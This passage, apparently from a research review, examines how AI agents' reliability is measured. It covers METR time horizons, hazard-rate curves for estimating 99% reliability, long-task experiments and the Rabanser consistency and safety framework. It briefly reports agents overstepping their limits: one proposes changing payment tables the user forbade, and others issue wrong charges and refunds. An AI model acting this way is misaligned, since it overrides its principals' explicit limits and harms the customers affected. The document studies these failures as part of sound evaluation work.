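Their result is a reason for caution about TH2. They point out that the same nearly straight relationship may not hold for longer tasks. If tasks of 20 and 60 hours were about equally hard for AI, a small improvement could triple the horizon. If difficulty rose steeply at some length, a large improvement might barely lengthen it.

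### Levels and trends

Later in November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, tested how errors in the human times affect the doubling time. METR's original analysis averages the times of successful human attempts and treats the result as exact. The post allowed for the small number of attempts, the failed attempts and the tasks for which METR had only an estimate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

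The horizons themselves changed much more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raises them by 28% to 47%. When half the people give up on a task, the times of those who finish understate its difficulty, so METR's method makes the task look too short.

The trend is more robust because an error that affects all tasks alike cancels out. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the time between doublings stays the same. An error that grows with task length would not cancel. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, it would have understated their length most, and true progress would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

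For someone interested in the pace of progress, these errors are fairly small. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 amounts to a little over four months of progress. The errors are much more serious for a manager deciding what to hand over today. With a slope of 0.6, the success rate drops from 80% for a task at the 80% horizon to 66% for one 2.3 times as long.

Critics have also questioned whether the data can support any firm conclusion. One critic in the LessWrong discussion *How to game the METR plot* points to an early interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon that ran from under two hours to more than 20. The reply is that many other curves fit the success rates reasonably well and still give an exponential trend. The wide interval also weakens the trend less than it appears to. According to METR, it describes how an estimate might change with an entirely new set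 of tasks, whereas models on the chart have mostly faced the same ones.

The shape of the trend is less certain than its recent speed. METR's 2025 paper found that an exponential fitted the data up to that March much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would eventually rise faster. A later analysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four trends to the Time Horizon 1.1 results and found that they matched the past almost equally well but gave very different forecasts. According to its title, the 80% horizons are also off by an order of magnitude, a much larger error than the factor of two that METR found when it tried other curves. The 80% horizon is closer to what a user needs to know, but the data give a less certain estimate of it than of the 50% horizon.

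### Clean tasks and ordinary work

Some critics accept the statistics but doubt that the tasks resemble real work, and METR largely agrees. Its tasks have complete instructions and a clear test of success, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. In METR's first paper, agents did worse on the messier tasks. In later work, their results dropped substantially when METR judged the output as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

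METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the lengths of the horizons differed widely. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A critic quoted by Transformer, an AI news site, objects that the other fields do not provide independent support for the trend, because many of their human completion times are guesses, the tasks are just as artificial, and AI companies train heavily for all of these tests. If so, the same flaws could produce the same trend in every field.

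*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) tries to measure the gap with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. Naam used scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to extend METR's chart to newer models. For the same models, the resulting 80% horizons were 33 times as long as the one for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on September 1, the extended chart gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

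Naam's reconstructed figure of 26.7 hours is probably too high. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about 40 hours, an 80% horizon of four to seven hours is more likely. Even with that correction, the 80% horizon would be 20 to 35 times as long as 12 minutes.

Some of the remaining gap may reflect the tasks people give agents at work. Naam discusses the objection that some internal tasks may be impossible. If one in ten tasks of every length is impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than one in five is impossible, the agent has no 80% horizon. METR avoids this problem by removing tasks that turn out to be faulty. An office cannot do the same, because discovering that a request makes no sense is part of the work.

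### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

Even an 80% success rate is far below the reliability needed for unattended delegation, but METR does not publish a 99% time horizon. Measuring one directly would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short because agents almost never fail on those. It is hard to design such tasks and to measure reliably how long humans take on them.

The result would also depend heavily on flaws in the tasks and choices in the analysis. Among 100 equally weighted tasks, one with a broken scoring program would be the only failure allowed at a 99% success rate. The same task would hardly matter at a 50% success rate, which allows 50 failures.

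METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. If that is right, the 99% horizon is also doubling every few months, but the growth rate alone does not determine whether it is now seconds, minutes or hours.

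## Estimating 99% reliability from success at different task lengths

METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, more than the 228 in the whole Time Horizon 1.1 suite. Lijo's rule for auditors gives the same number for an error rate of 1%. Until someone builds such a test, researchers have to extrapolate figures for 99% reliability from tasks on which agents fail more often.

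One way to make this estimate is survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live or machines run. Its central quantity is the *hazard rate*, the chance of failing in the next stretch of time, given no failure so far. For AI agents, time means how long the work would take a human, not how long the agent runs.

### A constant hazard

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed the simplest such model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If the hazard rate never changes, the chance of completing a task of length t is

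S(t) = 2^(−t/h₅₀),

where h₅₀ is the 50% horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, and the horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 16-hour horizon has a 4.2% chance of failing in each hour's worth of work, whether it is the first hour or the fifteenth. Doubling the length of the task squares the success rate, so the agent completes 25% of 32-hour tasks.

Under the model, a task can be thought of as a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt. The chances of completing each step multiply, as they do in an unattended chain of tasks. The steps don't have to be equal, because the predicted chance of success is the same for one 60-minute step as for six 10-minute steps. An agent with a 50% chance of completing each day's work therefore has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord took the model's reasonable fit to METR's data as indirect evidence that agents are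 not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Under a constant hazard, the horizon for any success rate p is h₅₀ × ln(p)/ln(0.5), where h₅₀ is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. METR first measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons as 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. That ratio is about a quarter rather than the predicted third, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error.

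People did not fit the pattern as well. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting mistakes. He also pointed out that pooling people of different abilities could produce the same result even if each person had a constant hazard.

In a second version of the essay, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Ord adds that if developers reduce a constant hazard by some factor, all the horizons lengthen by that factor. METR found doubling times of 212 days for the 50% horizon and 213 days for the 80% horizon, which suggests that agents were improving in this way. That would support METR's expectation that the 99% horizon follows the same trend, but the evidence is weak because METR derives both horizons from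 the same two-parameter curve.

### A falling hazard

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with the Weibull curve, which adds one parameter:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h₅₀)^k).

The hazard is constant when k is 1. It rises when k is above 1, as it does for a machine that wears out, and falls when k is below 1, as it does for products whose defects show up early.

Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6. The value of k changed little as models improved. The improvement came from changes in the curve's other parameter, which lowered the hazard throughout the task. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) puts Hamilton's estimates at 0.6 to 0.9 for the strongest models and about 0.37 for people.

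In February 2026, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard because the extra parameter, k, was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been decisive, since an extra parameter always improves the fit.

For an agent with a 16-hour horizon and k = 0.6, the chance of failing is 12% in the first hour of work but only 2.6% in the sixteenth, if the agent gets that far. The agent would complete 20% of 64-hour tasks, compared with 6% under a constant hazard, but only 88% of one-hour tasks, compared with 96%. A falling hazard therefore helps someone who reviews the work and can tolerate failures, but not someone who wants to hand over short tasks unchecked, because many of the failures come early.

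### One agent, three 99% horizons

METR's logistic curve gives a third set of predictions. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the curve's average slope on the original task suite was roughly 0.6. The table shows the predictions of all three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic, slope 0.6 | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
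|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 76 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 5 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 20 seconds | 1 second |

The longest estimate is about twice the shortest at 80% reliability and 17 times the shortest at 99%. The gap grows because the curves differ in how much the failure rate falls as tasks get shorter. On short tasks, cutting the length to a tenth reduces the failure rate to about a tenth under a constant hazard, a seventh on the logistic curve and a quarter on the Weibull curve. Going from 90% to 99% reliability means cutting the failure rate to a tenth, which takes a much larger cut in length on the Weibull curve than on the others.

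The estimate depends as much on k as on the choice of curve. With k = 0.9, at the top of Hamilton's range, the 99% horizon is almost nine minutes, ten times as long as with k = 0.6.

According to Ord, the 99% horizon in Hamilton's fits is one-twentieth as long with the Weibull curve as with the logistic curve. The gap is wider than in the table because each curve has its own fitted parameters. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve as the more plausible starting assumption, but calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

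The human data are a reason to distrust the Weibull curve for very short tasks. With k = 0.37 and a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours, people would have a 99% horizon of 0.06 seconds. But research on human reliability cited in METR (2026) puts the failure rate on trivial tasks at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100, and even trivial tasks take longer than 0.06 seconds. A curve that fits people reasonably well on hour-long tasks can therefore be badly wrong about tasks of a few seconds, and the same may be true for agents.

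### Why the data cannot choose between the curves

In the middle of the logistic and Weibull curves, on tasks of 8 to 32 hours, the predictions in the table never differ by more than two percentage points. Most of the information about a 50% horizon comes from this range, so a good fit there is weak evidence about the 99% horizon.

METR fitted both curves and several others to results from models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. It compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the missing results. The Weibull curve and most versions of the logistic curve did similarly well. After an adjustment for errors in the human times, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was 76 minutes on the logistic curve and 74 on the Weibull curve.

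Other data leave the same ambiguity. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared exponential and logistic curves on mathematical problems. The curves produced closely matching model rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper treats these horizons as summaries of one benchmark, not as measurements of how a model's reasoning breaks down.

One of METR's alternatives multiplies the logistic curve by 0.995, so that even the easiest task has a 0.5% chance of failure. This small change barely affects the 50% horizon of the agent in the table, but it cuts the 99% horizon from about five minutes to two. The agent then has no 99.9% horizon, because its success rate never exceeds 99.5%. METR based the 0.5% failure rate loosely on research into human reliability. If the ceiling were 99%, at the other end of the human range, the agent would have no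 99% horizon either.

Easy tasks could show which curve fits better, but a test would need many of them. On five-minute tasks, the agent in the table fails about 1% of the time on the logistic curve and 3% on the Weibull curve. A test would need more than 300 such tasks to have a good chance of telling these rates apart, even if the 50% horizon and the shape parameters were known exactly. For failure rates around 0.01%, even 10,000 to 20,000 tasks would be too few, because the chance of seeing no failures would be 37% with 10,000 tasks and 14% with 20,000.

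Agents tend to pass or fail all attempts at the same task, so repeated runs add much less information than new tasks do. Running the same few tasks thousands of times would therefore not solve the problem. METR also wants the tasks to be diverse, since a narrow set could miss the kind of task that the agent fails in real use. Its newest suite extends to longer tasks, which helps with estimating 50% horizons but does little for estimating 99% reliability.

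### Whether the hazard really falls

METR's data record whether each attempt at a task succeeded, but not when a failed attempt went wrong, whereas a medical study records when each patient died. Concluding that the hazard falls "as a task goes on" therefore requires assuming that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a ten-hour task. Zhao points out that this assumption can't be tested with METR's data, because they never include the same task at two lengths.

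Longer tasks are usually harder. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated how difficult METR's tasks are for AI from the pattern of successes and failures, and found that the logarithm of human time accounts for 81% of the variation in difficulty. A lower success rate on long tasks could therefore mean that errors accumulate over many steps, or that long tasks more often contain a step the model cannot do. The remaining variation also matters, especially for short tasks. If success is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, as Nguyen and Fithian's results imply, a change of a fraction of a percentage point could move a 99% horizon from 30 minutes to 2.

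Differences between tasks can also look like a falling hazard. Suppose one task in ten is impossible for the model at every length, and the other nine have a constant hazard with a half-life of 18.9 hours. The overall 50% horizon is then 16 hours, and the success rate on one-hour tasks is 87%, almost the same as the 88% on the Weibull curve with k = 0.6. The success rate starts low and then declines slowly, as it would if agents were most likely to fail early, even though the hazard on the nine possible tasks is constant.

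The two explanations have very different consequences for users. If the hazard falls within each task, the agent is 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than 50 seconds. If some tasks are impossible, it has no 99% horizon on a random mix of tasks, but a user who can recognise and remove the impossible ones can expect 99% reliability on the rest up to about 16 minutes. In that case, choosing the right kind of task improves reliability far more than choosing a shorter one. METR found that GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, which suggests that the differences between kinds of task are large.

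Ord had raised the possibility of mixed hazards in a footnote to the 2025 essay. Zhao proves that they could produce almost all the curves in question. A mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard can produce any Weibull curve with k below 1. It can also produce any logistic curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, which is true of the curves for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. These curves are compatible even with a hazard that rises within each task. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard but varied the rate between tasks. A Weibull fit to the pooled results gave k = 0.53, which would imply a steeply falling hazard under Hamilton's method.

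### What repeated runs add

Zhao instead looks at how often two runs of the same task both succeed. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task, because the total risk is the same. If the hazard falls within a task, the second hour of a two-hour task is safer than a fresh start, so two one-hour runs are as risky as one task of more than two hours. If the hazard rises, they are as risky as one task of less than two hours. Unlike pooled success rates, this comparison allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

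Zhao applied it to METR's public data on models up to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. For Opus 4.6, running a task twice was as risky as running a task about 1.4 times as long once (95% interval 1.2 to 1.9). This suggests a rising hazard, the opposite of Hamilton's result. The same was true for nine of the ten strongest models in the main analysis of the Time Horizon 1.1 data. No model's interval clearly indicated a falling hazard in any of Zhao's formal analyses.

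The case for a rising hazard is much weaker than these counts suggest. Runs launched together may succeed or fail together for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a server fault, which would make the hazard appear to rise. When Zhao compared only runs from different batches, five of the ten models had enough data, and three of them, not including Opus 4.6, still had intervals that excluded a constant hazard. When Zhao used only tasks for which METR had timed people, none of the ten models had an interval that excluded it. The method also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, which nobody has established.

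Even a solid result would have two possible explanations. Errors may compound, making an agent more likely to fail the further it gets, or a task's difficulty may grow faster than the time a person needs for it, even if the agent doesn't get worse as it works. The analysis therefore undermines the claim that hazards fall within tasks, but it doesn't establish that they rise.

### Unequal and broken tasks

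Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length already affect 80% horizons. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* gives an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but only 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random. Someone who delegates tasks as they come in needs the random-task figure. It is lower because hard tasks reduce the success rate more than easy ones can raise it, since an agent that already succeeds 80% of the time has little room to improve.

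METR's figure for the same model was 15 minutes. In the comments, a METR researcher replied that METR's curve already reflects the spread because it is fitted to every attempt at every task. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar statistical model and found 80% horizons for recent AI models about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the reanalysis had treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. If so, 0.8 minutes is too short. But if 80% horizons from statistical models of this kind can differ by more than a factor of ten, a 99% horizon from any one of them deserves little weight.

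Broken tasks can distort estimates even more at high success rates. METR warns that if broken tasks kept every score at or below 98%, every model's 99% horizon would be zero. A fitted curve may hide this problem by representing the failures as a high hazard in the first few seconds of work, which lowers the estimate of k. The Time Horizon 1.1 update removed some flawed tasks, according to *METR Time Horizons*, but getting the share of bad tasks far below 1% is much harder than removing the obvious ones.

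Fitting a better curve cannot distinguish between these explanations. Zhao proposes stopping the same task at several points and running each version many times, which varies the task's length but not the work up to each point. Researchers could also insert an error partway through to see whether the agent recovers.

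## Experiments that lengthen, repeat or disturb a task

Researchers who build their own tasks can vary the length of the same task, which is not possible with METR's data. They can also run a task several times, reword the instructions or make the agent's tools fail, to see whether the agent still succeeds.

### Adding steps without changing the work

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task so simple that most language models can do a single step almost perfectly. The model receives a list that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, it is given one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The model is therefore given both the knowledge it needs (the list) and the plan (the words). Only the number of steps grows, so a failure on a long version must come from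 carrying out the plan.

*Step accuracy*, p, is the probability of doing one step correctly. Suppose p is the same for every step, steps fail independently, and any mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing H steps is then p^H. Setting this equal to a required success rate s and taking logarithms of both sides gives H ln(p) = ln(s), so

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

With a step accuracy of 0.99, the success rate reaches 50% at ln(0.5)/ln(0.99), or about 69 steps. With 0.999, it takes 693 steps.

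| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

This is Ord's constant hazard, counted in steps instead of hours, so cutting the error rate to a tenth again allows tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. On a test of single steps, such an improvement could appear as a rise from 99% to 99.9%, and the small size of that gain is the illusion in the paper's title. Doubling the task length at 50% success from 64 to 128 steps requires step accuracy to rise only from 98.9% to 99.5%, and the next doubling requires about half that gain. Time horizons could therefore keep doubling even while progress on short tasks appeared to slow.

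Accuracies also multiply when they differ from step to step. Kahn (2026), in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, describes a chain of three medical AI tools with accuracies of 90%, 85% and 97%. Together they scored 74%, the product of the three accuracies.

### Errors that breed errors

Sinha and colleagues first tested models that had to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but the best of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of keeping the total right for 15 turns. If its accuracy were the same at every step, it would be about 95% or less per step, well below its accuracy on the first.

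Step accuracy fell as the task went on. This could have been because the context, the text the model processes at each turn, grew longer, or because it contained the model's earlier mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history of earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

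Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length alone reduced it. The more errors the history contained, the further accuracy fell. Length affected larger models less. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and the largest Qwen3 model were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they too made more mistakes when the history contained wrong answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue a text in the most likely way will tend to follow errors with more errors.

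Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that did not reason, but instructing them to check their answers only partly solved the problem.

A separate test gave each model many words at once and measured the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. By the formula, these lengths correspond to step accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. GPT-5's list was 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although their step accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. GPT-5's step accuracy implies 99% success on only about 98 steps. Numbers can also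 be added in any order, so the model may not have needed to do 2,176 steps one after another.

### Whether success falls steadily or suddenly

The formula predicts that success falls by the same proportion with every added step. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested this on 10,664 runs of four artificial tasks. In three of them, the agent kept account balances, followed a variable through a series of assignments, or edited a short string. In the fourth, it followed a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link to find the next. Mittal compared three curves for each of the 36 combinations of model and task. The formula's curve, which Mittal calls a geometric law, fitted best in 28.

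That support is weaker than it sounds. The comparison included only a straight line and a sudden threshold as alternatives, not the logistic and Weibull curves that researchers have fitted to METR's data. Step accuracy also fell during long runs, from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, rather than staying constant. The hidden-chain task, the closest to an agent's ordinary work, fits the law particularly badly.

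| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |

If Qwen2.5-72B had a constant step accuracy, its 87% success on eight steps would imply 76% on 16, but it succeeded in only 13% of 16-step runs. All the success rates for this task are multiples of one-fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 runs. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because several models show the same sudden drop. Formatting errors may be part of the cause. Across the whole study, 21% of runs included output that the software could not read as a valid action, and this happened more often on longer tasks.

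Mittal also projects the results to the lengths of well-known tests and of real work. Projected success falls from 42% at eight steps (the length Mittal assigns to GAIA, a test of general assistants) to 24% at 100 steps. The stated method does not produce these figures. With the average step accuracy of 0.61 that Mittal reports, the formula gives 0.61⁸, or about 2%, at eight steps and practically zero at 100. Mittal may instead have made a projection for each combination of model and task and then averaged them. A few nearly perfect combinations would then keep the average up while most of the others fell to zero. In that case, the projection describes a mixed group of models, not any single agent. An agent with a constant step accuracy that completed 42% of eight-step tasks would complete about one in 50,000 hundred-step tasks.

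In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened more realistic tasks. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They measure a task's length as the fewest actions that would complete it, so an agent's unnecessary actions do not add to the length. For example, buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes at least eight actions. To lengthen a task, they either insert steps that the agent cannot skip or join several tasks into one.

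In all four settings, success dropped sharply once tasks passed a certain length, but that length varied a great deal. Success on web tasks collapsed after very few additions, and robot tasks became much harder with even a small increase in length, while success on operating-system and database tasks held up for longer. Constant accuracy per step would not produce this pattern, because the first additions would then reduce success the most. However, each addition could contribute a different number of actions, so part of the sudden drop may reflect a jump in task length.

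Wang and colleagues also had an AI judge sort failed runs into seven kinds. In one of their database examples, an early query fails to exclude deleted records, and every later analysis uses the inflated figures. In another, the user forbids changes to the payment tables, but a later clean-up step proposes one even though the instruction is still in the context. Planning and memory handling accounted for much of the failure on long tasks. The evidence for the judge's accuracy comes from only 40 runs. The judge agreed with one human annotator more closely than two human annotators agreed with each other, so the boundaries between the kinds are not sharp.

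### Where the three studies conflict

Sinha and colleagues found that deleting earlier turns helped models that did not reason. Mittal found the opposite, with each doubling of the number of steps cutting the odds of success by 50% when the history was shortened, compared with 36% when it was kept in full. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline.

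Both results can be right, because deleting history can help when it removes wrong answers and hurt when it removes useful notes. In the adding task, earlier turns consist mostly of old totals, and the model needs only the latest one. In other tasks, the history may contain intermediate results that the agent needs later. Mittal's experiment is good evidence against cutting the history indiscriminately, but it does not rule out harm from long contexts, which Sinha and colleagues measured directly.

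The studies also disagree about how much improving the models will help. Sinha and colleagues found that larger models kept going for many more turns, with no sign of diminishing gains. Wang and colleagues argue that better base models are unlikely to be enough without better planning and memory. Mittal argues that collapse is certain at some task length because step accuracy never reaches 100%.

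The choice of models explains some of this. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, so their results offer little basis for predicting how stronger models will perform. Mittal's nine models include GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and open models such as Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, and none was near the frontier in 2026. Sinha and colleagues showed that reasoning can remove one cause of falling step accuracy and greatly extend the length of task a model can handle. Mittal's argument about certain collapse is correct under the formula, but a step accuracy of 99.9999% would postpone a 50% failure rate to about 690,000 steps, so the practical consequences depend on how close to 100% an agent's step accuracy gets.

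### Succeeding once or every time

A researcher who runs the same task k times can count it as solved if at least one run succeeds, or only if all k do. Papers call the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k. If every run has an independent chance p of success, they are

1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k.

Two agents with the same average success rate can look very different on these measures.

| Agent | At least one success in five runs | Success in all five runs |
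|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks | 60% | 60% |
| Has a 60% chance on every run | 99% | 8% |
| Always succeeds on the same 90% of tasks | 90% | 90% |
| Has a 90% chance on every run | Over 99.9% | 59% |

Real agents lie between these extremes. GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks near its time horizon, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each attempt at that last third, it would solve 66% of all the tasks at least once in five attempts and 34% in all five. With independent 50% chances on every task, the figures would be 97% and 3%.

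Counting one success among several attempts is reasonable when something can pick out the good attempt, such as a test suite that accepts or rejects a program. Without such a check, the user has four or five answers and does not know which is right. Success in every run matters more for work that repeats unattended. If an agent had a 90% chance of getting each monthly payroll right, independent of the other months, it would have a 28% chance of getting through the year without a mistake.

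Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times to measure this kind of consistency. They turned off the deliberate randomness in models' answers where the settings allowed it, but the same model still succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others. This happens because small numerical differences in the computation can change what a model writes. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways.

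According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the original formula for scoring consistent outcomes mistakenly gave zero to any task unless its runs all succeeded or all failed. The corrected score for a task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five now gets 0.36, and one that succeeds in three gets 0.04. Five failures score 1, the same as five successes. The least accurate of the 15 agents completes 16.7% of tasks but scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, because it usually fails.

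### Changing the conditions

Repeated runs are one part of the framework that Rabanser and colleagues adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The framework has twelve metrics in four groups.

| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome across runs; similar mix of actions; similar order of actions; similar use of time and money |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail; when data formats change; when the request has different wording |
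| Predictability | Stated confidence that matches the success rate; higher confidence on successes than on failures; a combined score for both |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a broken rule; mildness of the harm when the agent breaks one |

Rabanser and colleagues applied the metrics to 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24, so each task accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy.

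The researchers tested robustness by making tools fail at random 20% of the time, changing details such as field names and date formats, and having GPT-4o write five new versions of each request. A robustness score is the accuracy under the changed conditions divided by the normal accuracy, capped at 1. Most agents handled broken tools and new formats well. Rewording the requests lowered accuracy more, with scores between 0.76 and 0.96. An agent that normally completes 75% of tasks and has a score of 0.84 completes about 63% when users phrase their requests differently.

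For predictability, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% every time is perfectly *calibrated*, but its ratings don't show which tasks went wrong. *Discrimination* is the chance that a random success has a higher rating than a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Newer models had become much better calibrated, but discrimination had improved only on τ-bench. On the tracker, discrimination ranges from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent has the lowest discrimination. That agent completes 80% of tasks, but its ratings barely distinguish its successes from its failures, which limits their use for deciding what to review.

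Safety scores were generally high, and the newest models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench.

### Accuracy and reliability over time

The tracker's overall reliability score is the plain average of three groups of measures. It excludes the fourth group, safety, so that a good average cannot hide rare but serious harm.

| Score | Lowest of 15 agents | Highest of 15 agents | Most accurate agent |
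|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Consistency | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Safety, scored separately | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months in which accuracy improved greatly. The first version of the study covered 14 models up to late 2025. In that version, according to Kahn, reliability improved half as fast as accuracy on one benchmark and a seventh as fast on the other. Kahn gives the slower rate for the customer service benchmark, but the study found slower progress on the other benchmark, GAIA, so Kahn may have swapped the two.

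The final version added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two newer Gemini models. It also blocked agents' access to several sources of GAIA's answers, including a file and copies on the web. The new models were noticeably more accurate. Reliability improved slightly on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives an accuracy of 62.8% with a consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark, and 79.5% with 0.84 on the other. The study does not include GPT-6 Astra or other models from the second half of 2026.

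The difference in pace depends partly on the scales. Robustness was already at least 0.84 for every agent, so it could not rise much. Between the lowest and highest scores in the table, accuracy rises by 63 points and reliability by 18. The contrast is smaller when measured by the distance from a perfect score, because the failure rate falls by 76% and the shortfall in reliability by 58%. The GAIA results are stronger evidence for the conclusion, because the newest models gained accuracy there without gaining reliability.

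### Objections to the combined score

A review on PREreview praises the framework but objects to its equal weights. A bank may care far more about broken rules than about varying costs, while a research assistant's users may have the opposite priorities. Rabanser and colleagues agree that the weights should depend on the use, and point out that consistency can even be a fault, for example in a brainstorming tool.

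The review also warns that correlated metrics may count the same quality twice. The tracker partly avoids this because its predictability score matches the combined confidence score for all 15 agents, so calibration and discrimination are not counted again in the average.

But the combined score depends partly on accuracy. It equals 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that completes half its tasks and always reports 50% confidence scores 0.75. One that completes 95% and always reports 95% scores about 0.95, although neither agent's ratings distinguish its successes from its failures. Some of the improvement in reliability could therefore come from accuracy alone. The ratings also add little information at present. By the tracker's figures, only three of the 15 agents scored better than they would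 have by reporting their average accuracy after every task.

The PREreview review raises two further concerns about measurement: models' statements about their own confidence can change with the wording of the question, and the safety scores depend on an AI judge that may be unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is a weakness. They defend asking models for their confidence because most users of commercial models have no other way to estimate it.

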